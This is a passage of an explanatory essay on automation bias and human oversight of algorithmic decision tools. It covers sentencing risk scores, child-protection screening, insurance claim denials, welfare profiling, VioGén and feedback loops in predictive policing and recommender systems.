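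Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. The state wanted judges to keep more low-risk offenders convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison, and it wanted to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges kept the final say in both kinds of case.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders whose risk scores fell just on either side of the cut-offs. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders who scored just above the line for longer sentences were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were 34% longer. So the scores influenced judges, but judges gave an alternative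 to fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders for whom the tool recommended one.

The nonviolent tool shifted prison time from people with low scores to people with high scores without changing the total. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this shift reduced crime, as it should have if the tool helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) likewise reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

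Age was part of the reason. The tool gave young people high scores because they are more likely to reoffend. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. After the tool came in, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. Judges could accept that a 20-year-old was likely to reoffend and still think prison was the wrong sentence, so a more accurate score wouldn't have changed their minds.

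Virginia's tool for sex offences could only recommend longer sentences, yet it made sentences shorter overall, which the state's Sentencing Commission didn't intend. Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that they suffer more for releasing someone who reoffends than for imprisoning someone who wouldn't have. A low score may therefore have protected them from blame for being lenient, much as Albright suggests the recommendation did in Kentucky.

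A judge who wants to be harsh can also use a score to defend the decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes judges who cited scores selectively to justify punitive conditions at pretrial hearings. If a judge mentions the score only when it supports a decision she has already made, those cases add to the agreement rate even though she did not defer to the tool.

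### When the hotline's scores were wrong

A software fault in Pennsylvania let researchers see how professionals respond to wrong scores in real cases. Call screeners at Allegheny County's child protection hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to estimate each child's risk of being reported again and of being placed outside the home. Screeners see the highest score for any child in the report, on a scale from 1 to 20. If any child scores 18 or more for placement outside the home, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

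For some time, the database wrongly returned zeros for some of the facts used to calculate the scores, so the tool could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to put the "mandatory" label on the wrong cases.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed markedly after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it.

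The screeners may not have noticed the fault. They had the caller's account and could look up the correct records, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) points out in its summary of the study. A screener who relied mainly on these and gave the score a little weight would disagree with it more often when it was wrong, even without suspecting a fault. Students in the flight simulator also had correct information on the gauges, but they could get through the task without looking at them, whereas a screener can hardly decide about a call without listening to it.

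Judges in Maryland seem to have been worse at discounting errors. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that the guidelines recommended, and found that these mistakes affected the sentences judges gave. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Perhaps judges notice more readily when a sentence is too harsh than when it is too mild. They may also have welcomed a reason to be lenient.

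### A tool that helped without being obeyed

The Allegheny study compared decisions before and after the tool's launch, but other things may also have changed in that time. Grimon and Mills (2025, revised February 2026) avoided this problem in *Better Together?* by running a randomised trial in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers there met each weekday morning to decide which new reports to investigate, with only minutes for each report.

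In a random selection of the trial's 4,681 cases, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The score drew only on records the workers could already read. They didn't have to consult it, but they did for at least 73% of decisions.

The tool did not change the overall rate of investigation, about 30%, but teams with the tool chose different families to investigate. They investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health. Children in the group with the tool later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the group without it.

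The teams with the tool investigated high-scoring children no more often than teams without it, so they didn't get this result by following the score. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score drew their attention to things it left out, such as who lived in the home and whether anything had changed since the family's earlier contact with the agency. The gains came mostly in complicated cases, including some where the team had recorded that it was unsure.

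The agreement rate and the weight of advice would both miss this kind of influence, because they measure only how close a decision is to the advice. Suppose a team would normally investigate a family because of its long history. The score of 17 sums up that history, so the team spends its few minutes on the latest call, learns that a violent partner has moved out, and decides against a visit. The tool has changed the decision, but an auditor would count it as an override.

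The finding about injuries is somewhat uncertain. Few children go to hospital with an injury in any given period, so the estimate probably rests on a small number of admissions. Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) tested a similar tool at another agency and found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. The pandemic disrupted their study, which was also too small to detect effects on children.

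Grimon and Mills think it also helped that the Colorado workers knew things the algorithm didn't and decided as a group. A screener working alone through a queue of calls might use the same score quite differently.

### Unequal overrides

Officials may override a tool more readily for some people than for others. In an online experiment, Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to predict how risky defendants were, with or without a risk score. The score tended to raise predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

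Judges have much more at stake than participants in an online experiment, but records from Kentucky show a related pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise an earlier study, which found that the racial gap in incarceration widened after judges there began using a risk assessment tool. Judges overrode low- and moderate-risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, and judges in whiter counties followed the tool more than judges elsewhere.

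Differences between counties in how often judges follow the tool can by themselves produce a racial gap in release rates. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 low-risk defendants. In the first, 900 are white and 100 are Black, and judges follow a recommendation of release for 60% of each group. In the second, there are 500 of each, and judges follow it for 30% of each group. Across both counties, judges release 690 of 1,400 white defendants (49%) and 210 of 600 Black defendants (35%), though no judge has treated the two groups differently. To close this gap, the second county's judges would have to follow the tool more often, or the first county's judges less often. Training judges to be impartial wouldn't close it.

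Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities in Virginia, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. Disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested in the Netherlands whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which they call selective adherence. They found it among members of the public, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert, but not when they repeated the experiment with civil servants. They ran the repeat shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of an algorithm had led to discrimination, and suggested that the scandal had made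 civil servants more careful. That is plausible, but their data can't rule out that civil servants were less prone to selective adherence all along, or that the first result was a fluke.

In child protection, overrides seem to have reduced racial disparities. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study of the Allegheny tool by Cheng and colleagues (2022), who found that following the tool alone would have led to racially biased decisions and that workers reduced the bias by overriding its mistakes. In the Colorado trial, using the tool seemed to reduce disparities in workers' decisions. Teams without it investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even at similar levels of risk. Teams with it investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Only 4% of the children in the trial were Black, so this result is less certain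 than the trial's main one.

These two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had a tool with the tool alone, while Grimon and Mills compared workers who had a tool with workers who didn't. Suppose Black families would be investigated 10 percentage points more often than similar white families if the tool decided alone, and 8 points more often if workers decided alone. If the gap is 4 points when workers use the tool, each has reduced the other's bias.

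De-Arteaga and colleagues also studied Allegheny County and found that the tool's arrival neither significantly reduced nor increased existing racial disparities, which is harder to reconcile with the other findings. Workers may have kept the tool from widening these disparities, as Cheng's result suggests, without the tool making their own decisions any fairer.

### Why officials depart from the tool

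The field and laboratory results differ partly because they measure different things. The flight simulator and mammogram experiments measured how people responded to advice the researchers knew was wrong. The override rates from Wisconsin and Kentucky combine good and bad recommendations, so a judge who rejects half of all recommendations could still be following most of the wrong ones.

Override rates also depend on how far the advice is from what officials already do. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in about 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen them, which left limited room for disagreement. Kentucky's high override rate may reflect the scale of change legislators wanted as much as the judges' independence.

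Still, officials often have information that the tool lacks, which gives them a reason to depart from it. Dane County's judge had a police officer's sworn account of each arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer too. In many experiments, by contrast, people see the same picture or figures that the software supposedly used, so they have less reason to think they know better.

Whether people follow an algorithm also depends on the kind of question it is used to answer. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks with a right answer, such as reading instruments or scans. Studies of people who reject algorithms have mostly involved forecasts, such as how students will perform or who will miss a court date. Even good forecasts of human behaviour are often wrong. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that predictions explained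 less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, even under ideal conditions. A judge who regularly sees people rated low-risk return to court may lose confidence in the tool, even though it ranks people better than chance.

Officials also have aims that the tool leaves out, as Virginia's judges did when they were lenient with young defendants. In a laboratory task, the participant is usually trying to get the right answer, which is also what the software is designed to do.

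Fear of blame is a less reliable reason for officials to depart from the tool, because it can also push them to follow it. Albright describes a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal over a low bail for someone who went on to kill. Part of the complaint was that the bail didn't match the risk assessment. But Dane County's judge went against almost half of the tool's harsh recommendations, so fear of blame can't have been decisive in that court.

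Judges had also been setting bail and passing sentence for years before these tools arrived, and they mostly lost nothing by continuing as before. Stevenson and Doleac argue that a risk tool is unlikely to change policy unless judges face a real penalty for departing from it. A benefits officer with a weekly target and a supervisor who may ask about every override is in a much weaker position to override a score.

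## How does advice become the decision when no rule says it must?

No rule obliges the benefits officer to follow the program, but her employer controls how many files she has to get through, how much work an override takes, who answers for a mistake, and how often she judges a case without help. Any of these can make it sensible to follow the program, even if she doesn't much trust it. *How Context Matters* (2025), a study of staff in Polish job centres, notes that research on over-reliance has focused on people's cognitive limits and has not systematically studied working conditions. Much of the evidence on working conditions therefore comes from journalists, campaigners and sociologists who examined one organisation at a time, and the organisations often dispute it.

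### Too little time to disagree

Suppose an officer has to review 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day. If she never takes a break, she has 126 seconds for each. Accepting a recommendation without reading the file takes her 30 seconds, and reading a file properly takes ten minutes. To finish all 200, she can read at most 33 files and has to accept the other 167 recommendations without reading the files, however conscientious she is.

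In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, reviewed claims. The company had a list, called PXDX, of the tests and treatments it would pay for with each diagnosis. When a claim didn't match the list, software marked it for denial and sent it to a company doctor to sign. Over two months in 2022, these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor signed 121,000 denials.

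Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so doctors at the insurer Cigna had formal authority over every such claim. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said that 50 claims took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It also said that nobody was refused care, because the review took place after treatment. Patients still got the bill, however. Nick van Terheyden, whose case ProPublica followed, was billed $350 for a blood test.

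Cigna's account of the list's purpose may be partly true, since the list could also approve matching claims automatically, and it isn't clear how many it approved. But the evidence about the denials is fairly strong. It includes internal spreadsheets, and Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed the denials.

The 1.2 seconds reflected the cost of reviewing claims, not a backlog. An ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims than to dispute them. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim, which was less than a proper review would have cost. The denials were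 profitable only if the doctors hardly looked at the claims, so a doctor who opened every file would have defeated the purpose of the list.

Few patients challenged the result. Cigna estimated that 5% would appeal. Van Terheyden appealed and lost, then went to an outside reviewer, who found that the test had been necessary. In May 2023, Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna about PXDX, ProPublica reported. She said that if reversal rates for another type of denial were any guide, PXDX was making people pay for care that their insurance should have covered. Two Cigna health plan members sued the company in California, according to The Hospitalist.

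### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

An office can also discourage disagreement by requiring paperwork for it. The UK Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC. It applies rules to migrants' records and recommends which action a caseworker should consider next. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests, which show that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

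In the office with 200 cases a day, suppose an officer must spend four minutes explaining each recommendation she rejects. If she rejects 20, she spends 80 minutes on explanations, and her time for each case falls from 126 seconds to 102. Each rejection therefore leaves her less time to find other recommendations she should reject. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people objected less when objecting required extra typing, even without a heavy workload.

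The Home Office's reply appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator on one of the requests. The department said it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also said accepting a recommendation doesn't carry it out, because staff still have to enter the action in a separate system.

That last point weakens Privacy International's argument somewhat. If accepting a recommendation leads to more data entry later, rejecting it might be quicker overall, even with the explanation. Without timings for both, nobody outside the Home Office can tell which is quicker. The regulator accepted the department's description of the tool, but it was ruling on whether the department could keep parts of the documents secret, and it didn't examine how officials behave.

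Privacy International and the Home Office also disagree about which decisions IPIC affects. Privacy International found references in the training materials to deportations, bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens living in Britain. The Home Office says that IPIC only helps decide which case a caseworker should take up next, never whether to grant an application or bail. Even so, a person near the top of an enforcement queue is in a different position from one below the cut-off. Computer Weekly reported that in August 2025 Privacy International complained to the regulator that IPIC and a second tool, used for electronic monitoring, broke privacy law.

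Asking officials to explain overrides makes sense because an explanation may expose a fault in the tool or prejudice in the official. Judges in Kentucky overrode lenient ratings more often for Black defendants. But when only overrides need explanations, a manager looking for carelessness has none to review for the cases where an official accepted bad advice.

### Few overrides in Poland and Spain

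From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" by how employable they seemed. About a third fell into the third profile, which made them ineligible for most forms of help, and they couldn't appeal. The program scored 24 items. It took eight from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview.

Counsellors could change the profile, but they had to type a justification, and an on-screen message reminded them that the system recorded every change. According to labour ministry figures cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018), counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. The two figures are consistent because counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each, and 0.58% of 234 is between one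 and two.

They were also short of time. The average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives lack of time as the main reason staff rarely overrode the system, and adds that they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

Counsellors could also influence the result less visibly by choosing which answers to enter, so the 99.42% figure does not show that the program decided all those cases. The form listed 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but neither homelessness nor a criminal record was among them. For a homeless person, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the only problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Some counsellors made sure that homeless people ended up in the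 third profile whatever the automatic score.

The ministry had advised counsellors to hide the list of answers from the people they were interviewing. A counsellor who had learned roughly which answers led to which profile could therefore get the profile she wanted without overriding the program or the interviewee knowing. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska later reported in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022) that staff did work around the program without openly correcting it. So the 0.58% understates the counsellors' influence, though nobody knows by how much. This hidden discretion didn't necessarily help the unemployed, who had no chance to correct a wrong answer.

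The ministry presented the program as an objective replacement for arbitrary decisions by staff, and said secrecy about the questions kept people from lying to get more help. It also refused to publish the scoring rules until Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, won their release in court. The state audit office later found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and in a government evaluation, 44% of job centres said it was useless in their daily work. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified in law what data the program could use, and the government decided to scrap the system by December 2019. The ruling was about who could set the rules, so it didn't settle whether counsellors were really making the decisions.

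Police in Spain have used the VioGén system since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer further violence. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by an organisation that examines algorithms, reports that officers keep the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas concluded that the decision was being left to an algorithm.

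That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% to research from 2014, so it can't show what officers do now. The article also describes discretion in only one direction, to raise the score if officers see a higher risk. Suppose they can't lower it, and they think the score is right for 60 women in 100, too high for 30 and too low for 10. If they raise it for five of those ten, they keep the automatic score in 95% of all cases despite disagreeing with it in 40%. In 30 of the 35 cases where they disagreed but kept the score, they couldn't lower it, so keeping it wasn't deference.

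According to an account of the audit's findings in the AI Incident Database, officers also raised the score less often when they felt overworked. That would support the argument about time, but the sample was not representative of victims or their lawyers.

The Spanish authorities have said little in reply. Eticas offered a free, confidential internal audit several times from 2018, and says the interior ministry welcomed the idea but did nothing. The government has also refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch in writing that the formula is simple and gives more weight to facts that research has linked to repeated violence, but he wouldn't disclose it. In The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms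 to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022), Juanjo Medina Ariza describes the published research on VioGén as relatively positive, though critics object that the researchers who produced it work on the tool with the government.

Spain revised its system, whereas Poland abolished its own. In January 2025, *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an order from the government's security department, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, set a new protocol. Official statistics from May 2026, *Datos estadísticos* (2026), describe four levels of risk, each with its own compulsory protection measures. An officer who accepts the system's risk level therefore also accepts a minimum response.

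In March 2026 the regional government, the Comunidad de Madrid (2026), called for a review because three of the last four women killed there had been rated low risk. This alarming pattern could occur even if the ratings were useful. Suppose that 90,000 women are rated low risk and 10,000 higher, and that a partner kills one in 30,000 of the first group and one in 10,000 of the second. Three of the four women killed would have been rated low risk, even though women with that rating faced a third of the risk of the others. Judging the tool requires knowing how many women had each rating, and judging the police also requires knowing what they thought before they saw it.

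### Who gets the blame

The Polish counsellors' fear of their supervisors made sense. The system recorded any change a counsellor made to a profile and her reasons for it, but if she accepted a wrong profile, her acceptance looked the same as any other.

This can lead an official to follow advice that she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose the program recommends cutting a household's payment, but the benefits officer is 60% sure that the household is entitled to the full amount. She would find a reprimand equally unpleasant for either mistake. If she overrides the program, she has a 40% chance of a reprimand, because her supervisor will certainly notice if the household turns out to have been overpaid. If she makes the cut and the household was entitled, her supervisor will find out only if the household appeals. At the 5% appeal rate that Cigna expected, her chance of a reprimand is 0.6 ×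 0.05, or 3%. Two-thirds of wronged households would have to appeal before the two choices carried the same risk for her.

Following the program doesn't always protect her. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people can take the blame for systems they barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect its passengers, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

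One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, and they stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' errors. Elish argued that years of automated flying had left them with little practice for such a situation, and that the automation's design had added to their confusion. The French investigators found faults in both the crew's actions and their training.

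Elish's idea that operators get the blame when a system fails is compatible with the officer's calculation that following the program protects her from blame, because the two apply to different audiences. Within the office, "the program recommended it" is a good answer to a supervisor who chose the program. If the mistake reaches a newspaper or a court, the office can answer that a human made the final decision, and show her signature.

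The doctors at Cigna are only a partial example. Van Terheyden's denial letter had a doctor's signature, and he suspected that she had not taken much care. She had probably spent about a second on his claim, in a system designed to work without the patient's file. But she could have refused to sign, which gave her more control than the pilots had, and the reporting mostly blamed the company.

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring a human overseer give false reassurance, because people are often unable to do the job, and so help agencies and software companies avoid responsibility for faulty tools. He is criticizing reliance on oversight alone, so it doesn't follow that a benefits office would do better with nobody checking.

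### Losing the ability to check

An official who has the time and freedom to disagree with a recommendation must still be able to recognise when it is wrong. That ability may fade if she seldom decides cases without help.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

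A fall of six points is large, though the margin of error runs from under two points to more than ten. The study's main weakness is that the researchers didn't assign the two periods at random, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed. The centres were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies counting those done with the software. Tired or hurried doctors would find fewer growths even if their skill were intact.

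Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they had got used to software that pointed out suspicious spots. That would be easier to reverse, but it would matter just as much to a patient examined without the software. The researchers called the result a "risk" of deskilling, and the study's design doesn't support a much stronger claim.

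The study didn't test whether doctors got worse at catching the software's mistakes. They plausibly did, at least for growths the software missed, because finding those takes the same unaided searching. In an office, a manager may well mistake such a decline for an improvement in the program. Suppose the program gives an officer 200 recommendations a day, 10 of them wrong, and she used to catch six of the wrong ones but now catches four. If she overrides nothing else, her override rate has fallen from 3% to 2%.

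### Signs that review has become a signature

*TechDispatch* (EDPS, 2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists mistaken assumptions about human oversight, including that the people in charge have the authority to decide and a workable way to override the system. An organisation can check both assumptions against its own records and look for other signs that advice has become the decision, though each sign can have an innocent explanation.

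| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviewers finish cases faster than anyone could read the file | The cases are simple enough to decide from a few facts on the screen |
| Reviewers approve cases in batches, without opening the files | Somebody has already checked the files at an earlier stage |
| Overriding takes more steps than accepting, or needs a supervisor's permission | The office studies the reasons and uses them to correct the tool |
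| Overrides become rarer when the workload rises | The extra cases are easier |
| Outside reviewers often reverse decisions that staff almost never override | People appeal mainly when they have a strong case |
| Reviewers can't say what they relied on apart from the recommendation | Experienced people sometimes judge well without being able to explain how |

Unopened files are the strongest of these signs that the advice has become the decision. If an officer never opened the file and her screen showed only the recommendation, she can't have based her agreement on the evidence. The office can find such cases in the program's log without knowing which decisions were right. If the log shows that she signed 200 decisions but opened only 33 files, the recommendation determined the other 167.

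## What happens when a system learns from the choices it shaped?

If an officer signs 200 decisions but opens only 33 of the files, all 200 decisions still go on record. If the benefits office retrains its program on those records, the 167 decisions she signed without opening the file will look as if a person had checked the advice and agreed with it. The next version of the program will probably repeat any mistakes in those files.

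The system enters a feedback loop: the ranking influences which cases officers examine, their work produces records about those cases, and the next ranking is trained on those records. This loop can preserve an error even if an officer reads every file she opens and never makes a mistake. Suppose the program has wrongly learned that large families are rarely overpaid. It puts their files low in the queue, nobody opens them, and so no new record contradicts what the program learned.

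### Two districts with the same crime

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with the same amount of crime. By chance the police have recorded 11 incidents in North and 10 in South. Each day a program sends the city's only patrol to whichever district has more recorded incidents, and the patrol finds one incident wherever it goes.

| | Recorded in North | Recorded in South | North's share of the records |
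|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| After 1 day | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| After 10 days | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| After 100 days | 111 | 10 | 92% |

South had as much crime as North throughout, but no patrol was there to record it. A manager who checked the program against the records would be impressed, because it predicted crime in North and the patrol found some there every day.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved what happens under a gentler rule, in which an officer picks between two districts at random each morning and the chance of going to each equals its share of the records. They modelled the records as red and black balls in an urn, one colour for each district. The officer draws a ball, puts it back, visits the district of that colour, and adds another ball of the same colour if there is crime to record.

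If the two districts have equal crime rates, the split of patrols eventually settles down, but not necessarily at half and half. North's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for proportions:

long-run share of North ~ Beta(North's starting records, South's starting records)

With one starting record each, every split is equally likely. With 11 and 10 records, North's share averages 52% and falls between about 42% and 63% two times out of three. With 600 and 300, it stays close to two-thirds. So if the police once recorded twice as many incidents in North because they patrolled it more, North will keep getting about two-thirds of the patrols, and further patrolling will not correct this.

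The result is more extreme when the crime rates differ. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding crime in one district and 11% in the other, the second district's share of patrols approaches 100%. Each visit there produces slightly more crime records on average, and those records lead to more visits.

The proof concerns the very long run, though. By a rough calculation, if both districts start with ten records, the district with more crime needs about 20,000 before it has twice as many as the other. One patrol a day would take several centuries to collect that many. Over any period that matters to a police force, the starting records and early luck would have more effect than a difference of one percentage point in crime.

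Patrols concentrate in the busier area faster when the difference in incidents between areas is larger, especially if the program discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days in two areas of Oakland, California, using earlier researchers' estimates of drug use. The busier area had 56.7% of the estimated incidents, but the model ended up sending every patrol there.

Crimes that residents report can weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where the patrols are. Suppose South has twice as much crime as North, and the program gives equal weight to residents' reports and patrols' discoveries. By the paper's formula, North gets about 27% of the patrols, although it has a third of the crime. This distortion is much smaller than if North lost all its patrols. But the calculation assumes that residents are equally likely to report crime everywhere, and Ensign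 and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they aren't.

### Correcting the records

The proposed correction is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit a district. Suppose patrols go to North on 90 days out of 100 and to South on the other 10, and find one incident each time. The program drops 90% of the incidents from North and 10% of those from South. That leaves nine from each, so the records show equal crime in the two districts.

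This throws away 82 of the 100 records. An alternative is to keep them all and weight each incident by one divided by the chance of a visit. The 90 incidents in North then count as 100 (90 / 0.9), and so do the 10 in South (10 / 0.1).

Neither version helps if the patrol never goes to South, because there is nothing to keep or weight. This happens in the table above, where the patrol always goes to the district with more records. The household ranked 350th has the same problem. To correct its records, an office has to give every case some chance of being examined, for instance by opening a few files at random.

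Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on a version of PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur, by simulating a year of patrols 300 times. The results varied greatly between runs without the correction, but with it they fluctuated around the right split. All of this evidence comes from proofs and simulations. It shows that the loop can arise in a simple program with honest police and accurate reports, but not how large it has been in any real city.

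### Do recommendations make people more alike?

An online shop has the same problem when it learns from purchases that its own recommendations prompted. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users who chose items from recommended lists. They measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. If two people have each watched ten films and five are the same, the result is 5/15, or about 0.33.

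Some similarity is desirable, since people with the same taste should end up with many of the same films. Chaney and colleagues compared each algorithm with an ideal one that predicted exactly what every user would enjoy. When they trained an algorithm once, users became slightly too alike and then drifted back. When they retrained it after every round on the choices it had influenced, users' similarity rose steadily further above the ideal level, but they didn't enjoy their choices more. Users who lost the most enjoyment tended to have become most like their nearest neighbour.

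The set-up may partly explain the lack of any gain. On average, the simulated users knew in advance 98% of the value they would get from an item, so they had little to learn from recommendations. Real people choosing among thousands of unfamiliar songs know far less.

*T-RECS* (2021), a paper introducing software for such simulations, repeated the experiment with 400 runs per algorithm and got broadly similar results. The original description left some details open, and the researchers tried many readings of it before choosing the one that came closest to the original results, which makes the similarity weaker evidence for those results.

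Field experiments have produced more mixed results. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, some saw ten podcasts chosen to suit their musical taste, while others saw the ten most popular among people of their age group, gender and country. The personalised list increased podcast plays by 28.90%. Among people who played at least one podcast, it narrowed the range of categories each person listened to by 11.51%, but increased the differences between listeners by 5.96%.

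The personalised list led more people to try a podcast, and these extra listeners may have had narrower interests, so the 11.51% isn't a clean measure of cause and effect. The other figure shows that personalisation made people less alike than lists based on popularity did. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chaney's simulation, where a popularity ranking also made users most alike overall. Spotify fixed the recommendations before the trial began, so the trial tested only a single pass through the loop.

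Holtz and colleagues describe two other field experiments with conflicting results. Claussen and colleagues (2019) found that personalisation narrowed what each person consumed, even in parts of a website that weren't personalised. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found that recommendations left each person's range unchanged or wider but narrowed the group's range. A group's range can narrow while each person's widens. For example, if four people who each bought a different book all switch to buying the same two, each person's range grows from one book to two while the group's shrinks from four to two.

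*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates many rounds of recommendation and choice, using real purchases from Amazon and listening histories from Last.fm, a music service. The simulation retrained eight algorithms every month for two simulated years and varied how often people followed the recommendations. On the Amazon data, three algorithms made users more than twice as similar to each other when people always followed the recommendations as when they never did. On the Last.fm data, the largest increase was about 15%. The effect therefore depends heavily on the algorithm and on what people are choosing.

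Barlacchi and colleagues also report that each person's consumption became less varied over time with every algorithm, and they attribute this to the feedback loop. That explanation is doubtful because the decline followed a similar course however often people took the recommendations, even when they never did. Something else is probably responsible, possibly the model's assumption that people choosing for themselves draw heavily on popular items and on things they have bought before.

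### Guidance that adapts to each person

Unlike a patrol program, which learns about whole districts, a consumer service can run a separate loop for every user. Yeung calls the result a "hypernudge", meaning guidance that a system continuously adjusts for each person in response to what she does and to trends across the population. The company also receives her data and can use it for other purposes.

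In Yeung's example, Google Maps changes the route when a driver ignores a turn or when live data show congestion ahead. Facebook's news feed worked in a similar way when Yeung was writing. The more photos people clicked on, the more it showed them.

The navigation loop is easier to correct than the patrol loop, however, because the app's mistakes show up in its data. If the app sends too many drivers down a side street, they slow down, their phones report it, and the app can send the next drivers elsewhere. The patrol program gets no evidence of its mistake, because nobody is in South to record what it missed. The news feed is between the two, because a person who stops clicking on photos gives the system a sign that it was wrong, but she can't click on a post it never showed her.

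### Is it manipulation?

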